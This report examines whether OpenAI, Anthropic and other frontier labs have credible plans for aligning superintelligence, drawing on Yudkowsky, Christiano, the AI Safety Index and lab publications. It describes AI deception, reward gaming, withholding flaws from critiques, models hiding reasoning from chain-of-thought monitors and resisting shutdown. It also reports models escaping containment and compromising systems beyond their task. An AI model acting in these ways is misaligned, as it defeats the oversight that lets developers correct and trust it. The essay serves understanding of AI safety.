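# Do frontier AI labs have a credible plan for aligning superintelligence?

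## What a plan would have to do, and the argument that none exists

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people would have little chance of correcting it once it was running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general models. They say they are building AI that will exceed human ability, and each has published some account of how it will keep that AI aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, holds that none of these accounts is a plan.

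The labs' best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

All of this depends on the person's judgement. An answer's rating reflects its real value plus the rater's error, and training pushes the rating up. Random errors would average out over thousands of comparisons, so the real value would rise, but human errors have a pattern. A rater in a hurry prefers the confident answer, or approves code with a flaw in a file that nobody opened. In MIRI's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls such errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model can therefore learn to exploit them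 and get higher ratings without giving better answers. Raters catch most of this when the work is simple, but they may catch very little when it is a new branch of mathematics or the design of the next AI system. The rating is then no longer a good measure of the answer's real value. Researchers call attempts to fix this scalable oversight, which usually means giving the rater an AI assistant.

A plan for superintelligence has to deal with that weakness and with a good deal else. Four questions cover most of it.

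1. **What property is the AI to have?** It might obey its developers, or accept correction and shutdown (researchers call this corrigibility), or hold good values of its own. These can conflict, since an AI confident in its own values may see a reason to resist shutdown.
2. **How do the developers instil it?** The answer has to include a reason to expect good generalization, meaning that behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain.
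3. **How would anyone know before a failure is irreversible?** Developers can test behaviour, read the reasoning a model writes out, or study its internal computations. A plan has to say how much each kind of evidence is worth against a system that might be trying to pass.
4. **What happens if the evidence is bad?** Somebody needs the authority to stop, a threshold for doing so, and an answer to the point that competitors may carry on.

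### Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* is a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky calls the list poorly organized, but its central points form one argument.

His standard for success is very low. He would accept a system that could do some world-changing piece of engineering with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof of safety, or an AI that shares human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to the history of activation functions, the small formulas inside a neural network. For decades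 researchers mostly used the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Its successor, the ReLU, is just max(x, 0) and works far better. He thinks the right ideas for alignment may be equally simple, but doubts that anyone will find them in time.

For Yudkowsky, the deadline is what he calls the first critical try, the first time developers run an AI able to kill everyone. His examples include a system that can design self-replicating nanotechnology and pay a stranger online to mix the first ingredients, and a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Scientists normally reach a working design by trying others that fail. Developers can still do that with weaker systems, and Yudkowsky grants that they will learn "all sorts of information" from them, but once a system can kill everyone, a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to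 learn from it.

Alignment training therefore has to happen below the threshold, and its results have to hold above it, because developers cannot let an AI take a lethal action, see whether the operators die, and then penalise it. But the more capable system will have options its predecessors lacked. An AI cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it could succeed, so a tendency to do so may first appear when it is fatal. Yudkowsky also gives a rough estimate involving deception, by which he means an AI behaving well in order to mislead the people training it. If deception is a typical alignment problem, at about the median in order of appearance, then around half of the others will first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. A sudden jump in capability would make this worse, because many safeguards could fail at once.

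One reason to expect good behaviour to lapse when conditions change is that training works on outputs. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to get through training and gain influence can give the same answer to every question in the training set, so the training procedure cannot distinguish them. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen goal inside a network, or for verifying that it is there. Even an AI that learned to care about exactly the reward signal would be dangerous, because the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of whatever issues it.

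He then makes his central claim, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He means that an AI's abilities will survive the change of conditions better than its good intentions will. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them whatever the task. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, and much the same reasoning skills work for chemistry and bridge-building. But training does not penalize a goal that matches the developers' intention in every training case and departs from it elsewhere.

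Yudkowsky argues that having people check an AI's proposals before acting on them would not be enough. If they could foresee all the effects of a proposal, he says, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field and its proposal would be of little use. He adds that an AI that understands its own situation can choose outputs that mislead the checkers, including about how capable it is. In point 42 he concludes, "There's no plan." He says a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades ago.

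Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. If an AI can kill everyone and has the wrong goals, there is a first critical try almost by definition. How much good behaviour will lapse is an empirical question that depends on how much the first lethal system differs from the last safe one. Yudkowsky expects a large difference, and the essay's one substantial piece of evidence for this is human evolution.

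### The evolution analogy

Natural selection shaped humans over a very long time by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. In the ancestral environment, people who liked sweet food, sought sex and protected their children tended to have higher fitness. Humans evolved to want those things, but hardly anyone wants inclusive genetic fitness itself. For most of prehistory the difference was invisible, because acting on those desires also increased fitness. Then, in a very short time by evolution's standards, humans developed a great deal of technology, including contraception, which let them satisfy the same desires without passing on their genes. Their abilities, meanwhile, still worked in environments very different from the ancestral one, including on the Moon.

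In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training procedure, fitness to the training score, and the ancestral environment to the training data. Contraception stands for whatever a superintelligence will be able to do that earlier AI systems could not.

The analogy holds up as an existence proof. Optimizing hard for a simple criterion produced a general intelligence that does not pursue that criterion, and the mismatch appeared late. The analogy is much weaker support for near-certain failure, because nobody was steering natural selection, whereas a developer can inspect the product halfway, stage an artificial version of the contraception problem, train on that and start again if the result is bad. Paul Christiano, whose reply to Yudkowsky comes next, thinks breeding animals is a better comparison. If people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he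 thinks those humans would quite likely have these traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme throughout, he expects it to fail only very far beyond present human abilities. This is also a thought experiment, and animal breeders have never had to manage animals smarter than themselves.

The evolution analogy is also imperfect because developers do not want an AI that pursues its training score, which is only a stand-in for what they care about. Parents kept loving their children after contraception arrived, and a lab would welcome an AI that kept an equivalent attachment and forgot the score. The remaining worry is that evolution determined which attachments humans ended up with, and nobody chose them. Yudkowsky expects critics to point to differences between evolution and machine learning, and answers that they are discounting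 the only observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. That case is a good reason to worry, but a single case cannot establish how likely the same outcome is with AI.

### What MIRI changed in 2025

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, make much the same argument for general readers but propose a different remedy. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that whoever first built an aligned AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single deed large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example, which he did not recommend, was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He thought restraint by the big developers would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. The 2025 works call for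 such a halt by international agreement. On that view, no lab can have an acceptable plan for building superintelligence with present methods.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, answered *AGI Ruin* in the month it appeared. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements, though he admits to stating most of the disagreements without argument. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that a wide range of inner motivations would produce good behaviour in training, and that no current alignment plan has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration.

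His first objection concerns the critical try. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on that try, but accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring that nothing learned beforehand will help. Researchers can study toy models of alignment failures and work towards standards for understanding a network's internals that they cannot yet meet. Yudkowsky did allow for learning from weaker systems, so the dispute is over how much of that learning will carry over to the critical try.

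Christiano thinks much of what developers learn from aligning weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, because he expects no great leap in capability. He argues that developers train continuously as capability rises, and that no foreseeable way of building AI requires them to align a weak system and then switch on a vastly stronger one. Google DeepMind's approach depends heavily on this assumption of gradual progress. Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its best abilities for long, since training rewards impressive work and would select against any system that held back.

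Christiano disputes how Yudkowsky adds up the difficulties related to deception. He argues that researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it is dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they lose anyway, and if they succeed, they can study the problems that deception would have concealed. The other half of Yudkowsky's list therefore adds little to the overall difficulty. MIRI also tried and failed to find a formula for a corrigible agent, one that lets people shut it down. Christiano regards this as weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society as a whole has spent so little effort on it.

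The most important disagreement is over whether checking alignment work is easier than doing it. "Verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain," Christiano writes, and he expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI's hope of an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as able as a human researcher that works on aligning its successors, depends on something like this being true. Verification is plainly easier where there is an agreed test, as with a formal proof that a computer can check, but this is less clear when the claim is that a model will behave well in a situation nobody can set up as a test. In a footnote, Christiano lists difficulties he considers as serious as Yudkowsky's, including that an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people could not recognize even after examining its proposals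 for a very long time.

He also rejects the complaint about plans, at least as Yudkowsky states it. He suspects that surviving worlds do not have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for, and that Yudkowsky has no clear picture of what successful plans look like. But he would like to start from something that "looks like it could work on paper" and revise it from there. That standard is still demanding, but it is fairer to a company than requiring a plan that answers every objection in advance.

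By November 2026 Christiano sounded much more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026, Forbes Australia) reports that he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, which raises E in the notation above. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he had used a figure of about ten per cent for the expected loss of value from AI risk, and more if AI came soon. He added that many people who care about the subject would go higher. An expected loss and the chance of a takeover are different quantities, so the two statements are not directly comparable.

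He had not adopted Yudkowsky's whole view either. His 2022 reply already allowed for an abrupt AI coup. It also observed that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He argued then that there was a real opportunity to learn by trial and error. A three-year warning suggests, but does not prove, that he thinks the labs are running short of time to use it.

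### An outside assessment

People can find the labs' plans inadequate without accepting the argument about the first critical try or the evolution analogy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) bases that verdict mostly on what companies have written down and done. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

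The "existential safety" domain has four indicators: a company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. To satisfy the strategy indicator, a company should have an agenda that is highly likely to solve the core alignment problem, be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system, and state when it would halt. These requirements overlap heavily with the four questions above. An A requires a comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards. A D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition, from December 2025.

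The staff found regular research and planning at the three leaders, but no explicit strategy for ensuring that AGI stays aligned or under control. They also found no published estimate from any of the nine companies of the risk that alignment or control fails. These findings depend partly on what counts as a strategy. Google DeepMind, for example, has published a long technical report on AGI safety, which the staff describe but classify as part of its research agenda. Some of the reviewers' complaints differed from Yudkowsky's. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, because "detection is not prevention". Another argued that alignment is inadequate as a primary strategy, since models had arguably been too compliant in the largest harms so far, such as psychosis, suicide and cyberattacks.

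The Index has limits as evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and cannot verify what companies report, so a firm with good private plans and poor disclosure would score badly. The panel also leans towards people who already take extreme risks seriously. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, had initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk before he called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the grades. Still, the reviewers judged whether a strategy exists and how specific it is, and readers can check much of that against the companies' own documents.

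The six failing companies had published little that anyone could check. Meta had gone furthest. Version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated April 2026, adds loss of control as a risk category, and the company promises a public description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown. But the new version also replaces the instruction to stop development at the critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". Elon Musk's xAI had a risk management framework, dated August 2025, that set some numerical thresholds and included a commitment to shut down a system in certain cases. Reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

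Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy. The staff found no public strategy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, or from the French company Mistral. The comparison is not quite even, because Chinese firms tend to follow government standards, while American firms write their own voluntary policies. But the Chinese framework that mentions preventing loss of control is non-binding guidance, and the reviewers described deferring entirely to government on this subject as "complete passivity".

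The Future of Life Institute found that the better-graded companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

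## OpenAI: using AI researchers to align stronger AI

OpenAI plans to build AI that can do alignment research, and to have it work out how to align stronger systems. The company announced this plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), where it admitted that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence and that methods such as RLHF would fail once models were much smarter than the people supervising them. It set up a team called Superalignment to solve the problem within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI pledged to the work 20 per cent of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by then.

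### The Superalignment plan

The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The team would use scalable oversight to train it on work that people find hard to judge, and would also study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot.

After building the model, the team planned to search automatically for situations in which it behaved badly and for signs of trouble in its internal computations. It would test these checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. Once OpenAI had an AI researcher it trusted, it would run that researcher on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems step by step.

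In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he expected AI to take over alignment research one type of task at a time. People would do the rest, so total output would depend heavily on the last few per cent. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, the same staff could produce about a hundred times as much research, and at 99.9 per cent about a thousand times. Leike expected the first automated researchers to work out how to align a better version of themselves, rather than solve superintelligence alignment. That version would then do the same for its successor. He said nobody knew what the final solution would look like, though he hoped it would include some mathematical guarantees.

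OpenAI set itself the demanding goal of convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. It said much less about what would happen if it failed. If it could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let the company and the field "plan appropriately".

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's main experiment addressed generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to stand in for human supervisors and a large one to stand in for a superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained the large model on those labels, including the mistaken ones, and tested it against the correct answers. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with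 perfect supervision.

A large model that simply copied its supervisor would make the same mistakes. The researchers hoped it would do better, because it had already learned a lot from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. The labels might only need to show it which task to do. They measured this with a fraction called the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak score)

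Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of answers right, while the large model gets 90 per cent with perfect supervision and 75 per cent when it learns from the small one. The share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50 per cent. A result of zero would mean the large model did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task.

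| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Often above 50% for the largest models | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closer pairs | Clear gains, especially for larger students |
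| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | A further 10 to 20 percentage points |

On the language questions, the extra method rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. This made it less likely to copy its supervisor's errors.

Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task that RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In the method that helped in chess, the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still. This method was the closest to Leike's idea of each model aligning the next, but in early tests it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with preferences.

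The researchers also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more readily than the models in the experiment copied a small model's errors. And the pretraining text probably contained many human-level answers to questions like those in the experiment, but nobody can give a superhuman model superhuman examples. The strong models in the experiment had no reason to mislead their supervisors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong model can learn more than a weak supervisor knows, but little evidence about whether it would use that knowledge honestly.

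### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its about 25 remaining members. Sutskever, then a board member, had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman the previous November and had not returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

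In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

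Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach built on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models in development and less work on theoretical methods for future ones. Testing is a reasonable way to find faults in the next model, but it leaves open how OpenAI would align a model whose work its staff could not judge. The episode also damaged the plan's credibility, because the compute pledge was one of the few parts that outsiders could have held OpenAI to.

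### What OpenAI proposes now

OpenAI kept the central idea after the team ended. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, as the first of the company's three priorities. He expects that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The new goal is broader than the 2023 one because an automated AI researcher can also make models more capable. Alignment work would therefore have to keep up with progress driven by the same system.

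Pachocki distinguishes an AI that pursues the goal it is given from one that holds good principles and applies them in unfamiliar situations. He thinks good principles matter more in the long run, and wants AI to act with "honesty and integrity, and love for humanity" whether or not it believes anyone is watching. He describes two main ways to train for this, each with a serious weakness.

One is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks. Another AI usually grades the behaviour against a written specification. Pachocki says this works well on average but can be brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model generalizes to the rest.

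Pachocki's example is an incident earlier in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Pachocki points out that the models still obeyed a rule against manipulating people to gain access. They had learned that rule but did not apply the principle behind it to other actions outside their task.

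The models' abilities carried over to the new situation better than their restraint did, as Yudkowsky predicted. This is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the pattern will be fatal, because the models were doing a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI was able to investigate afterwards and change its methods, which is the kind of learning Christiano expects.

The other approach relies on what a model learned in pretraining. Developers can add text that encourages aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards the better characters it has learned to imitate. But a model that starts out with good-sounding thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. Pachocki believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. This risk is a particular problem for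 OpenAI's plan, because original research is a very hard objective.

Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But he also says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks that, for now, being able to test whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

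### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI's main way of testing this is chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards the model for good results but tries not to train on the reasoning itself, because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan might learn to leave the plan out and carry it out anyway. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI said that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

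In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. Sutskever was among the experts who endorsed the paper. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing".

Pachocki gives several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to train on many of those messages, so it is harder to avoid training on the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out any reasoning. He hopes to repair the method and combine it with monitors that read a network's internal activity. But OpenAI's main source of evidence is getting weaker as its models become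 more capable, and an automated researcher would need more supervision than any model so far.

Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants international coordination on AI development, and voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards. He still argues for building stronger models, because he thinks people will need aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

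### When OpenAI stops

OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes slow development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It had also found signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

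According to the August post, if monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI did not give a similar rule for alignment, such as how much evidence it would need before starting the largest run.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier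 AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. New capabilities can appear unexpectedly at each stage of AI development, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

It is less clear who at OpenAI is responsible for finding reasons to stop. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in The Next Web's *OpenAI preparedness team*. The reports do not establish that OpenAI stopped making these assessments. But a safety case needs a reviewer independent enough to reject it, and the Superalignment team's experience gives outsiders a reason to ask who at OpenAI has that role.

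### Can people trust AI to do alignment research?

The plan depends on people being able to use an AI's alignment research before they know how to align a superintelligence. MIRI objects that an AI good enough to do useful alignment research would already be dangerous, and that bad alignment work is hard to spot.

Filan put a version of the first point to Leike. He said an automated alignment researcher would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand very well how AI systems become misaligned, and asked what would be left for OpenAI to solve if it could safely build one. Leike replied that the order in which AI systems gain different skills is an empirical question. He said developers can measure how well a model lies or copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps. He also thought a model could be very useful on short tasks, such as suggesting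 the next experiment, without having long-term goals. And he said that because the automated researcher would not have to compete in a market, OpenAI could accept a safer and less capable version.

Events since then have weakened this answer. OpenAI's models learned to break out of a controlled environment while the company was still trying to build its automated researcher. They also now carry out whole research projects, not just short tasks. And if OpenAI needs automated research to keep up with its competitors, as Pachocki says it does, the company will find it harder to settle for a less capable version. None of this proves MIRI's stronger claim that every useful automated researcher must be too dangerous to use. A model that is skilled at hacking can still do good work under strict containment, as long as it can't escape.

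Leike answers the second point much as Christiano does, by arguing that checking research is easier than doing it. He adds that an AI assistant can help with the checking. A person may miss a bug in a long program but recognise it once the assistant points it out. Filan worried that this could go wrong without anyone noticing. People might reward criticisms that merely sound convincing, then use the resulting assistant to train the next one, which would be even better at sounding convincing.

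Leike agreed that this was a real concern and suggested a way to measure it. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then have the same kind of model write a critique. If the model can detect the flaw but leaves it out of the critique, it is withholding information. The test is useful for catching this, but it cannot reveal mistakes that neither people nor models recognise, and alignment research may have many of those. Leike said that experts disagree about which research directions are promising, and that he would not want to rely on their labels as the correct answers.

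The step-by-step approach makes each problem smaller but creates more chances to fail. If each handover from one model to the next had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. The real odds could be much better if people can find a failure and go back a step, or worse if a misaligned model helps to hide it. The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring therefore matters a lot to OpenAI's plan, because it makes failures harder to find.

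It also matters which parts of research AI learns to do first. Leike expected AI to get good at designing and running experiments anyway, because that is ordinary machine learning work. His team would have to get AI to answer harder questions, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He thought the same help would benefit alignment more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on alignment.

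Automated research could make models more capable well before it helps much with aligning them. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Developers can measure whether new code makes training cheaper, but they have no similar score for whether an idea about alignment is good.

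## Anthropic: preparing for easy and hard cases, and slowing down

When OpenAI published its approach to alignment in 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but praised the company for stating a plan at all. Their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their response, along with their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to come up with their own plans, with branches if the labs were unsure of important facts.

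Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) came closest to answering. In it, the company admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It expected to find methods by trying them on real models, and said it had "little attachment" to any particular plan. It also gave this as its reason for building frontier models, arguing that the most serious problems might appear only in AI with near-human abilities and that some safety methods work only on large models.

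### Three scenarios

Since Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be, it described three possibilities and what it would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient | Bring forward the benefits of AI, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with its effects on society |
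| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused research can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI, and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions prevent such AI |

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's variation on RLHF, in which an AI following written principles does much of the rating. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

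Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario. If that scenario turned out fairly easy, improving Constitutional AI step by step might be enough. For AI beyond human ability, Anthropic thought the most promising approach might be scaling supervision, its name for work on scalable oversight, which would use a small amount of careful human judgement to produce a large amount of AI judgement. It thought this could work because language models already learn a lot about human values in pretraining.

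Anthropic also hoped to use what it called process-oriented learning, which rewards models for following steps that people understand and approve, whatever the result. An AI that gets no credit for results has less reason to deceive anyone to achieve them. Anthropic thought this might work up to and somewhat beyond human level. But a model could learn to hide its real plan, which is the same risk that OpenAI sees in training on written reasoning.

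To study generalization, Anthropic worked on tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. A model that talks like a deceptive AI may only be repeating a passage from that data, or it may have learned a general idea that AI assistants are deceptive, in which case it will probably act deceptively in other situations too.

Anthropic gave interpretability a special role because the worst cases may look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful AI exists. A model that passes every test, including "honeypots" that tempt it to misbehave, may be well aligned or may only be pretending to be. Anthropic thought that telling these apart was nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called the research a "big, risky bet".

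### Is this a plan?

Readers on the forum LessWrong asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. An Anthropic employee declined to give official odds, but said that colleagues' views averaged out to a roughly even spread across the scenarios, with little evidence so far to change that. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and said nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

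According to the employee, Anthropic's first goal for the pessimistic scenario was to recognise it. Researchers might catch a weak model trying to deceive them while it was still bad at deception. They might also deliberately supervise a model badly, see whether it became misaligned, and track how the result changed with more capable models. But Anthropic was putting more of its effort into the easier cases, where it thought it could more easily raise the chance of success, say from 20 to 30 per cent.

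A commenter in the same thread objected that spreading probability evenly across scenarios lets Anthropic answer any argument against building bigger models by appealing to a different scenario. The company can say that building them is fine if alignment is easy, and that it has to build them anyway to gather the evidence if alignment is nearly impossible.

This is a serious weakness in Anthropic's answer to what happens if the evidence is bad. A published threshold would have helped, such as a list of experimental results that would make Anthropic declare the pessimistic case. Probabilities would not have helped much, because they would have been guesses. The company said it would always assume it might be in the pessimistic case until it had "sufficient evidence" otherwise. That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but Anthropic decides what evidence is sufficient. It also planned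 to commit publicly to building more capable models only if they met safety standards. The Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 Anthropic had weakened or dropped its earlier pledge to pause unilaterally.

The researcher and designer Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, also found the strategy unpersuasive, because Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and he wanted to know how they would resist it. He quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who thought the plan came down to "we are the good guys" and depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders.

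The pressure has grown since then, because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The portfolio is a reasonable way to choose research when nobody knows how hard a problem is. But as a plan for superintelligence, it lacks a rule requiring the company to stop even when stopping is expensive.

### Does good character carry over?

In much of its alignment training, Anthropic tries to give its model, Claude, a good character. The company has written a "constitution" that describes how Claude should act and why. For this to work on a superintelligence, the character Claude shows in training and tests has to hold when the stakes are far higher.

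The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He defines a "dangerous input" as a situation in which the AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, where it could not succeed, and it then has to behave well on dangerous ones from the start. This is Yudkowsky's first critical try, framed as a generalization problem.

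Carlsmith's solution has four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, then make sure it isn't faking. Next they study how its behaviour generalizes between safe inputs, until they understand this well enough to be justifiably confident that it will follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. Finally, they give the AI instructions that rule out going rogue.

Anthropic has some encouraging evidence on generalization. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it on very similar cases improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits. They also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though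 it had only practised being the adviser. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

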